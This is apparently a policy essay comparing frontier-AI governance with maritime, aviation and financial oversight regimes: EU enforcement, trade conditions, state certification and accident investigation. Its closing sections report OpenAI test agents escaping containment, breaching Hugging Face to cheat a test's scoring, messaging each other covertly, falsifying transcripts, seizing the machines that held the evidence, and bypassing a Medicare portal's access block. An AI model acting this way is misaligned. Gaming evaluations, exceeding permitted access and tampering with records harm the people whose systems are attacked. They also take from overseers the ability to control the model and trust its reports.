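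The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and may know the date firsthand. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

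On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

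The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI did not file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

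The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Commission had not publicly announced any of these measures by late November.

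Three months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A frontier model could be several versions out of date by the end of a case that long.

### Models that never reach the market

State C can inspect a tanker in its port before that ship sinks, but restricting market access can come too late for an AI model, which can do damage abroad before its developer has offered it to anyone. ECO reports that more than 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during a test, when there were no sales for a regulator to stop.

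Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Stan (2026) likewise says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

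Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission can act after an escape but has little say over the tests that might prevent one.

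Virkkunen has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Keeping the system off the market would protect customers, but the developer could still use it internally. Employees could alert regulators to risky internal use, since the AI Office has set up a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

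Even a successful restriction may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and moved to a different one. The testing practices that caused the problem could stay the same.

### Open weights

A port state's power to turn away a tanker has no equivalent for a model whose weights are already public. If the Commission asked the developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer could delete its own copy, but everyone who had downloaded the model could still run it or pass it on.

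Governments could still act against companies that host the model or sell services based on it. That would probably stop most commercial use in their countries, but it would not affect a criminal who runs the model on a private computer. The check has to come before publication to have much effect, and only the developer or its home state can ensure this.

A developer that gives its model away may also have little revenue in State C to lose. Denying market access is therefore least effective against Chinese developers whose open-weight models already compete with American ones, at least when those developers earn most of their money at home.

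### Foreign drug factories and airlines

Governments already make access to their markets depend on what companies do abroad. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner refuses or delays an inspection, and the Food and Drug Administration can then keep the factory's products out of the country. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 drugs from two plants in India owned by Ranbaxy, a generic-drug company. Manufacturing problems at the plants were sufficient grounds, so officials did not have to find a defective drug at the border first.

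Non-EU airlines need authorisation from the EU's aviation safety agency to carry paying passengers to the EU. The agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines in 2020, after Pakistan's government said that nearly a third of the country's pilots had suspect licences. It did not lift the suspension until November 2024. The doubts were about the airline's pilots and the officials who had licensed them, so its aircraft might still have passed a runway inspection.

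State C could treat an AI developer the same way, letting it sell any model there only if it also tested and secured the models it used internally and let outside evaluators check. A developer that refused would lose access to the whole market, so it could not avoid the rule by offering a different model. This would close much of the internal-deployment gap for any company that wanted customers in State C, and it seems the best answer to the objection that market access comes too late.

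The comparison is imperfect because a drug inspector examines the factory that makes the imported drug, whereas State C would be asking about models that it might never import. Evaluators would also need to see some of the developer's most closely guarded secrets. State A might refuse, since American export controls can cover showing sensitive technology to foreign officials, and Chinese law restricts handing data to foreign law-enforcement agencies. Any access would probably have to go through the home state.

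Advance notice can also weaken an inspection. For years the Food and Drug Administration often gave foreign factories weeks of notice before inspections, while many American factories got none. An AI developer given several weeks' notice could stop its riskiest internal work until the evaluators had left.

### Testing the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to apply EU rules worldwide. She argues that this happens when the EU market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. A shipowner faces the same choice, because a tanker cannot have one hull for European ports and another for the rest of the world.

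AI companies have often found it easy to treat Europe separately:

- **OpenAI** blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after a privacy order. It returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training.
- **Google** launched its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, when it had dealt with Irish regulators' privacy concerns.
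- **Apple** announced its AI features in June 2024 and brought them to European iPhones about nine months later, citing EU competition law.
- **Meta** released multimodal Llama models in 2024 under a licence that denied rights to companies and people based in the EU. (A multimodal model can work with images as well as text.)

None of the companies in these cases held its product back from the rest of the world until European regulators were satisfied. The cases are imperfect evidence about safety rules because they concerned privacy, competition or regulatory uncertainty. Those problems often involve features or legal notices that a company can change for one region.

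Safety tests are harder to limit to one market. A developer that tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is testing the same weights it will sell in the United States and Japan, and it would gain nothing by protecting those weights from theft only in Europe. But it can filter the model's answers more strictly for users in Europe than for users elsewhere. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be stronger for testing and security than for safeguards on the finished product.

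The EU's code of practice offers some support for this, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. But Meta has not, and a signature does not show how a company treats models outside Europe. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU, so outsiders cannot easily compare them.

### A combined market of middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers join with Europe to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Under their proposal, published in an October 2026 commentary and summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), developers would have to test models before deployment and submit to independent audits. The group could include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU countries.

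They would also share testing facilities and jointly monitor incidents, which would help governments that cannot afford their own AI institute. LaForge and Orr hope the group will agree on a common agenda in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

There seems to be no reliable public breakdown of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue by region, so any estimate of the group's leverage is rough. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29 per cent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 49 per cent in the United States. Both figures cover far more than AI, and the first includes countries outside the EU.

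The size of each economy is another rough guide. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2025 the EU produced about 18 per cent of the world's output, the EU and the other five countries together about 29 per cent, and the United States about 26 per cent.

Suppose the hypothetical developer earns its $10 billion of annual revenue in those proportions and keeps half after the cost of serving customers. It releases three important models a year, and extra testing delays each by 30 days. For simplicity, assume it earns nothing during a delay. This exaggerates the cost, because customers would normally keep paying for the old model.

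| Developer's choice | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Delay three releases in the EU only | $220 million |
| Delay three releases in all six markets only | $360 million |
| Delay three releases worldwide | $1.2 billion |
| Lose the EU market | $900 million |
| Lose all six markets | $1.45 billion |

If the rule covers only models sold within the group, the developer will release them elsewhere first. The rule would be more effective if it barred a developer from the group's markets for releasing an untested model anywhere. On these assumptions, the developer would rather leave the EU than accept a worldwide delay, but it would accept the delay to keep access to all six markets. Different assumptions could easily reverse either result, but pooling markets clearly increases the pressure on the developer.

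The group's members would also have to keep restricting access together. Each member's businesses would want the newest models, and a member that admitted those models before the others did might draw investment away from the rest. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers it unrealistic to pursue such leverage and recommends that safety advocates in these countries work on making the use of AI go well at home. That advice makes sense for a small country acting alone but is less convincing for the EU, which already has the legal powers and enough customers to make leaving its market expensive for developers.

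### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those in other fields, including maritime, environmental and security policy, mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in those other fields.

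This supports giving an AI treaty a real penalty, and denying market access is one of the few penalties governments could apply without sending inspectors abroad. But governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. A safety treaty that used trade as a penalty also might not work as well as a trade treaty, because countries often join trade treaties expecting to sell more, whereas a safety treaty would ask them to go without something they want.

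### Trade law and American retaliation

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would allow countries to place safety conditions on market access, within limits. Selling access to a model over the internet probably counts as a service under those rules. A country that has promised to open its market for computer services cannot normally shut out foreign suppliers, but it may take measures necessary to protect human life or health if it does not discriminate unjustifiably. The EU would therefore have to demand the same tests from Mistral, a French developer, as from OpenAI.

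The WTO has also accepted conditions on conduct abroad. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, accepted the ban's aim but found that the United States had treated some countries unfairly. It accepted a more flexible version in 2001. The case is only a guide, because it concerned trade in goods and relied on a conservation exception that the services agreement lacks. Still, it suggests a condition on internal testing could survive a WTO challenge if governments applied it evenly and let developers meet it in more than one way.

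The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can still appeal, which leaves the ruling unresolved, so political retaliation is a bigger concern than a legal defeat.

In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the next month over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation that could have led to more tariffs. The United States could also withhold its best models from Europe, as it briefly did from foreign customers under the export controls of June 2026. The EU would then lose the products it was threatening to keep out.

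EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would come to more than €5 billion a year, well above the hypothetical developer's EU revenue. European carmakers and drug companies would bear part of that cost and complain loudly. A larger coalition would be harder for the United States to punish all at once, but the United States could offer one member an exemption in return for letting the models into its market.

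## Auditing governments: from IMO and ICAO audits to a certifying body for AI

A country that shuts out a foreign AI developer on its own judgement will probably be accused of protecting its own companies. An international body could make the judgement instead, by examining either each developer or each government's supervision of its developers. Shipping, aviation and finance all have bodies that examine governments, and the main difference between them is what happens to a government that fails. In shipping very little happens, in aviation its airlines can lose routes, and in finance it may lose foreign investment.

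### How the IMO audits a government

The IMO began voluntary audits of its member states in 2006. Governments then amended several treaties, including SOLAS and the conventions on seafarers' training and collisions, to make audits compulsory from 2016 (IMO, *Member State Audit Scheme*). By the end of the first compulsory cycle, auditors had covered 168 member states, or 94 per cent by IMO's count. The second cycle starts in July 2027 and may last up to nine years, under revised rules (IMO, 2025).

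Suppose State B, the flag state of the corroded tanker, is due for an audit. The IMO gives it at least 18 months' notice. Other governments nominate auditors, the IMO's Secretary-General picks a team from them, and State B must agree to each member. The audit cannot start until State B signs a memorandum on its scope.

The auditors interview officials, read files and watch some of the administration's work. They check whether State B has put the treaties into its own law, whether it has enough surveyors, and how it supervises the classification societies that act for it. State B has 90 days from receiving the interim report to present a plan for fixing any failings, and should finish the work within three years of the audit.

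The new rules allow a shorter visit to governments that seem to be doing well, which means an average of at least 70 per cent across three scores: the share of treaty obligations the government reports meeting, the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance, and the share of earlier findings on which it has completed corrective action. If State B scores 90, 85 and 40, its average is about 72, so it qualifies even though it has dealt with fewer than half of its earlier findings. The auditors must still examine the areas those findings concern. But two of the three scores start from State B's own answers, so the IMO's checks on those answers are important.

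All IMO members receive the final report and the plan, though State B can have sensitive information removed first. The public sees them only if State B gave permission before the audit, so a government that expects a bad result can refuse. A public graph will show how far each audited state meets its obligations in nine areas, such as legislation and accident investigation.

### Findings without penalties

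IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026) describes what the first audit cycle found. Many governments had gaps in their maritime laws, too few qualified staff, and agencies that coordinated poorly. Some made notable progress afterwards, but the number of failings that governments had effectively fixed "remained limited". Some did not report on their progress, and the scheme had no structured way of dealing with them.

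The IMO's audit scheme still has no penalty. The IMO's Council, made up of member governments, will now review each state's progress, so the slowest will face some embarrassment. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Ramps Up Campaign to Close Flag State "Enforcement Gap"* (2026) describes a two-year campaign of advice and support that starts with small island states and the least developed countries. This will do little to change registries that make money from lax supervision.

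Port inspectors could impose the missing penalty, but they make little use of the audits. Under the Paris MoU's rules, a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag state has had an IMO audit. The flag state only needs to confirm that it has a final report and, where necessary, a plan to fix its failings, so it can meet this condition even if it did badly in the audit.

The lack of a penalty may also be one reason so many governments let the auditors in. An AI body that could only advise would probably recruit members easily but struggle to change how they regulate.

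### Aviation and Mexico's downgrade

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also audits governments and publishes how well each state's oversight of aviation meets its standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes this system in its survey of possible models for AI. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national regulators can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether other countries' authorities meet ICAO standards, and can restrict the airlines of a country that fails.

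In May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico's safety rating from Category 1 to Category 2 after finding that the country's aviation authority did not meet several ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. U.S. airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' planes under their own flight numbers, which disrupted Delta's partnership with Aeroméxico. The FAA sent experts to help, Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the Category 1 rating in September 2023.

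The penalty fell on the airlines, although the regulator had failed. This gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government for reform, but it was unfair to any Mexican airline that already met high standards. It also helped American competitors, which could add flights to Mexico while travel recovered from the pandemic. The FAA applied an international standard but decided for itself whether Mexico had met it.

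Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The audits can explain only a little of this improvement, because ICAO started its compulsory audit programme only in 1999, after better engines, radar and pilot training had already made flying much safer.

### The grey list

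The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets 40 standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check whether a country has the required laws and whether those laws produce 11 outcomes in practice. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" if it agrees to fix them, and the worst cases go on a black list.

When FATF puts a country on its grey list, banks often check their customers there more thoroughly and may decide that some are no longer worth the expense. FATF itself does not fine the country or tell banks to stop dealing with it.

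In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was gray-listed. However, a country with weak financial regulation may also have other problems that drive investors away. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to adjust for, but they could adjust only for those in their data.

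The effect also varies widely. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment into the country rose in both 2022 and 2023. Investors apparently wanted to be in Dubai and Abu Dhabi enough to accept the extra checks. A country with the best AI models or chips might be just as hard to pressure with a public listing.

Governments have passed more laws. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that compliance with the 40 standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen, because launderers hide it.

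| | IMO | ICAO and the FAA | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the government | Auditors nominated by other governments | ICAO, and separately the FAA | FATF and its regional partners |
| What the public sees | A graph; the full report if the government agreed beforehand | ICAO compliance levels and the FAA's category | The assessment and the grey and black lists |
| Cost of failing | No direct penalty | Limits on flights to the United States | Costlier banking and often less investment |
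| Who pays first | Nobody | The country's airlines | Its banks and companies |

### An International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose combining these arrangements in an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the states that met them, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. It would not certify companies or models. To be certified, a state would need both the required laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Assessors could also look at results, as FATF's do.

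Members would put pressure on states without a certificate through two trade restrictions. They would ban imports of AI products from those states, including ordinary goods made using AI trained there, and would stop exporting advanced AI chips and other inputs to them.

In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write both restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. This requirement is meant to address a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is expensive, so each member would rather leave it to the others, and often nobody does it. Under the IAIO, trade with an uncertified state would stop automatically. A member that kept trading would risk its own certificate, so governments that didn't want to punish a state would have to organise to change the rules.

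Small states could join without building an expert regulator. They could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, while their own courts and ministries imposed any penalties. Outside inspectors might also be easier to trust. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his agency to a lift inspection company, whose certificate people believe more readily than one from the building's owner.

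The paper also sketches the laws that a certified state might need. Companies would need a licence to train and release a model above a threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations. Developers that used large amounts of computing power would need a separate licence, as would data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

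With the chip speed used in the earlier training example, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the two sample thresholds fit together quite well:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The smallest data centre that needs a licence could therefore train the smallest model that needs one in about a month. But these figures date from 2023 and were low even then. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the sample threshold. The EU's current threshold is ten times the sample threshold, and the American states' is a hundred times. Trager and colleagues expected the IAIO to keep adjusting the figure.

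### One state that fails

In the recurring example, the developer has its headquarters in State A, trains its model in State B's data centre and sells access to users in State C. Suppose States A and C have certificates and State B has applied for one.

State B has copied the model licensing law word for word. But the assessors find that its AI regulator has four employees, has never refused a licence and accepts the data centre's chip count without checking it, so they deny State B the certificate.

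State A now has to stop its chip companies from selling to State B. The developer can go on training with the chips already in the data centre, but they will fall further behind each year. State C has to bar the model, even though the developer has its headquarters in a certified state, because the import rule depends on where the developer trained the model.

The developer can train its next model in another country, or it can tell State B's government that it will leave unless the regulator improves. State B could lose its largest data centre, so it hires more inspectors and asks the IAIO to monitor the site in the meantime. The assessors return, State B gets its certificate, and the restrictions end.

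This would be a good outcome, and the pressure would come from a company that State B wants to keep. However, any other developer in State B would also have lost its foreign customers, even if it was careful, while a careless developer in a certified state would have kept its foreign customers until its regulator caught it.

The restriction on ordinary goods would be much harder to apply. Suppose a carmaker in State C sells a car whose brakes an engineer designed with help from the barred model. A customs officer cannot tell this by looking at the brakes, and the engineer may not have kept a record. Timber certifiers face a similar problem, since a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other, so they certify every company that handles the wood. Doing the same for every business that uses a chatbot would be far too expensive. A workable rule would probably cover only the models themselves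 and services built directly on them.

Even under that rule, no one could recall an open-weight model that companies in State C had already downloaded. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve accordingly.

### Judging the most powerful states

As of December 2026, none of the main AI powers would pass the sample standard, because the EU, China and the United States do not require a licence for each large training run or large data centre. New York's RAISE Act comes closest among American state laws. From January 2027 it will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but not to obtain a licence. The IAIO would have to begin with a weaker standard or wait for its largest members to pass new laws.

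Trager and colleagues see a deeper obstacle in disagreement among the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). All five broadly agree about aviation safety and want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they agree much less about AI. Some may want strict rules mainly for their rivals, or may see an audit as a chance to find out what a rival's best companies can do.

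The paper suggests a board modeled on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This would give the United States and China a reason to join, and seats would change hands as other countries caught up. It would also let the states with the most advanced developers help decide whether their own regulation was good enough.

Even an independent board would hesitate to fail the United States. If it did, State C would have to give up most of the leading models, while American companies would lose only their customers in State C. If all the members acted together, American companies would lose much more, but many more governments would have to explain to their own businesses why the best models were no longer available. The scheme would therefore discipline a small host like State B far more reliably than the countries where most frontier developers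 are based.

In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which had certified it. They did not have to decide whether American aviation oversight as a whole met ICAO standards. IAIO members might similarly find it easier to bar one dangerous American model than to withdraw the United States' certificate, and the rules could allow both.

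### What the auditors would learn

An inspector who checks a frontier developer properly may learn how it trains its models. Trager and colleagues think that international inspection of the most advanced companies would probably spread their secrets, through the inspectors themselves or through attacks on their computers. This is one of their main reasons for proposing to certify states. The developer would show its evidence to officials in State A, and the IAIO would examine only how well those officials did their job.

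If the protection keeps assessors from seeing the developer's evidence, they have to judge State A's regulator largely by what it chooses to show them. A government that wanted to protect a national champion could hand over orderly written procedures and leave out the test results that its regulator had ignored.

Writing the standards could also reveal secrets. Suppose a developer in State A finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations should fall to 10²⁵ to cover equally capable models. But if State A asks the IAIO to lower the threshold, every rival learns that such a method probably exists. If it says nothing, the threshold becomes too high as soon as others find the same method.

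The IAEA faced a similar problem after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in 1991. It began to use information from national intelligence services, which only a few staff who had signed confidentiality agreements could see. Governments could also brief the director general in private. A state could likewise recommend an AI threshold without giving its reasons, though other members would be less likely to believe it. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to ease the problem but not solve it. They also note that some useful tests, such as whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, reveal very little sensitive information.

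### When a major member leaves

Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version of their plan could unravel if a key state left. Members would then have to cut off one of their most important trading partners, because that version requires them to punish outsiders.

Suppose four states have certificates. Trade in AI with State A is worth $50 billion a year to each of the others, and trade among States B, C and D is worth $10 billion a year to each partner. State A leaves. Each remaining member must now choose between trading with the certified states and trading with those outside:

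| State deciding | AI trade if it stays | AI trade if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State C, first | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| State D, second | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| State B, last | Nothing | $70 billion |

Each departure makes the next one more attractive, until the regime is gone and every state has its full trade back. State A can foresee this, so the threat of losing its markets may not keep it in the regime. If trade with State A were worth only $15 billion to each of the others, State C would do better to stay, and the regime would survive.

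The example leaves out the value of safety, which might persuade some governments to accept the loss. It also assumes that governments decide one at a time, although they could promise each other to stay. But it shows why a compulsory ban works well against a small state and badly against a large one. In the weaker version of the plan, where members may choose whether to restrict trade, States B, C and D could keep their certificates and go on trading with State A.

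The FAA's treatment of Mexico suggests a compromise in which members could bar only new models and services from an uncertified state and let existing ones stay on the market. In the example, a state would still do better by leaving than by staying. But the immediate losses would be much smaller, so governments would have more time to persuade State A to return before anyone else left.

### Inspectors, a ban or a UN system

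Belfield also wants an international agency to certify states' regulation of frontier AI, but models it more closely on the IAEA. The agency would share the benefits of AI as well as monitor safeguards, and inspectors would eventually visit data centres. A separate agreement would stop states without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips.

Auditors could check on AI developers through the chips they use. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment subject to nuclear export controls. Auditors could also check chips without seeing what they were computing, for example by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips that the data centre had reported as idle. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

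The design assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model would suit AI. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the IAEA's compulsory inspections cover only states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that copied this would exempt the United States and China, where inspection matters most. The IAEA also refers violations to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

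A ban on developing superintelligence would need even closer inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. A licensing system can still work if a national regulator makes a few mistakes, but one secret training run might defeat the purpose of a ban. Certifying each government's regulator would not be enough, because the agreement's members would need to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

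The chip restrictions are also the part China is least likely to accept. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is based in Beijing, and many of the report's contributors work for Chinese companies and research institutes. The report presents export controls as part of a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the report's two leaders, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, which uses chip controls as one of its main incentives. Experts who agree that AI needs common safety rules can evidently support quite different ways to enforce them.

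The report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as a reason to act quickly. Those figures come from a monitor that collects news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press interest in AI. A UN system would also give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers but could be harmed by an accident. Countries might take longer to agree on a UN system than on a club of allies, whose members would trust each other with more secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later.

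Governments can combine a UN audit body with real penalties. ICAO, a UN agency, audits states and publishes the results, and the FAA decides separately which airlines to restrict. An AI body could likewise audit states, and governments could use its findings when deciding which models to admit or where to sell chips. China could then accept the audits without endorsing American export controls, and no member would have to cut off a major trading partner to keep its own certificate. Unlike the IMO's audits, these would need to be public by default, because a government cannot easily justify restricting trade on the basis of a confidential report.

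## Accidents: investigation, liability and insurance

An audit can find a weak regulator before anything goes wrong. After an accident, shipping relies on two other sets of rules. One requires a state to find out why it happened, and the other ensures that oil spill victims have an insurer to claim from. Frontier AI has no equivalent of either, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents caused two incidents that would have tested both.

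### Which state investigates a shipwreck

The IMO's Casualty Investigation Code took effect on 1 January 2010, according to the IMO's *Proposal for a review of the Casualty Investigation Code* (2024). SOLAS makes the Code's first two parts mandatory, while the third is guidance, according to *Conventions and Resolutions* by MAIIF, an international forum of accident investigators.

The flag state must ensure an investigation of every "very serious marine casualty", meaning an accident that kills someone, destroys a ship or severely damages the environment. For lesser accidents, the guidance recommends an investigation if it is likely to help prevent future accidents.

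Suppose State B's tanker sinks in State C's territorial waters and two sailors from State D drown. States B and C must notify each other and State D without waiting for all the facts. They then try to agree on who will lead the investigation. If they cannot agree, each can run its own.

States C and D both count as "substantially interested" because one suffered the pollution and the other lost its citizens. If State B leads the investigation, it must let them take part as far as practicable. If they ask for the draft report and promise to keep it confidential, State B must send it to them, and they normally have 30 days to comment. National law must give the investigators the power to board the ship, interview the crew and collect evidence.

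The investigation exists only to prevent future accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or decide who should pay, and the police and courts can hold their own inquiries. An engineer who skipped a check is more likely to admit it to an investigator who is not building a case against him.

The investigating state sends its report to the IMO, where a sub-committee looks for lessons. In January 2015 the Bulk Jupiter, a Bahamian-registered ship carrying bauxite, sank off Vietnam, and 18 of its 19 crew died. The Bahamas found that the cargo had probably become unstable because it was too wet. The IMO warned shipowners about wet bauxite that September, but mandatory rules on the cargo took effect only in January 2021.

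Other reports arrive too late to be much use, or not at all. A Council of the EU paper mentions long-standing problems with how states apply the Code and with the quality and timeliness of their reports. *Casualty Investigations* (2026), from the marine insurers' association IUMI, warns that safety improvements may come too late as a result. IMO members are reviewing the Code and plan an online facility to show each investigation's progress.

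### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took a limited amount of private data and gained control of some servers.

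Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The company had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

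OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with outside advisers that included the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

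- They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.
- They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and their reasoning.
- They could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of these terms.

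OpenAI and the researchers also agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents concealed their actions. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

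They concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could cheat it.

The researchers' evidence was weaker than the data from a ship's voyage recorder, which sits in a protective capsule. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the falsifications the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained control of the computers that held them, so the researchers could not rule out deletions.

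The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier OpenAI incident came to light because of this one. In June, during another test, an agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

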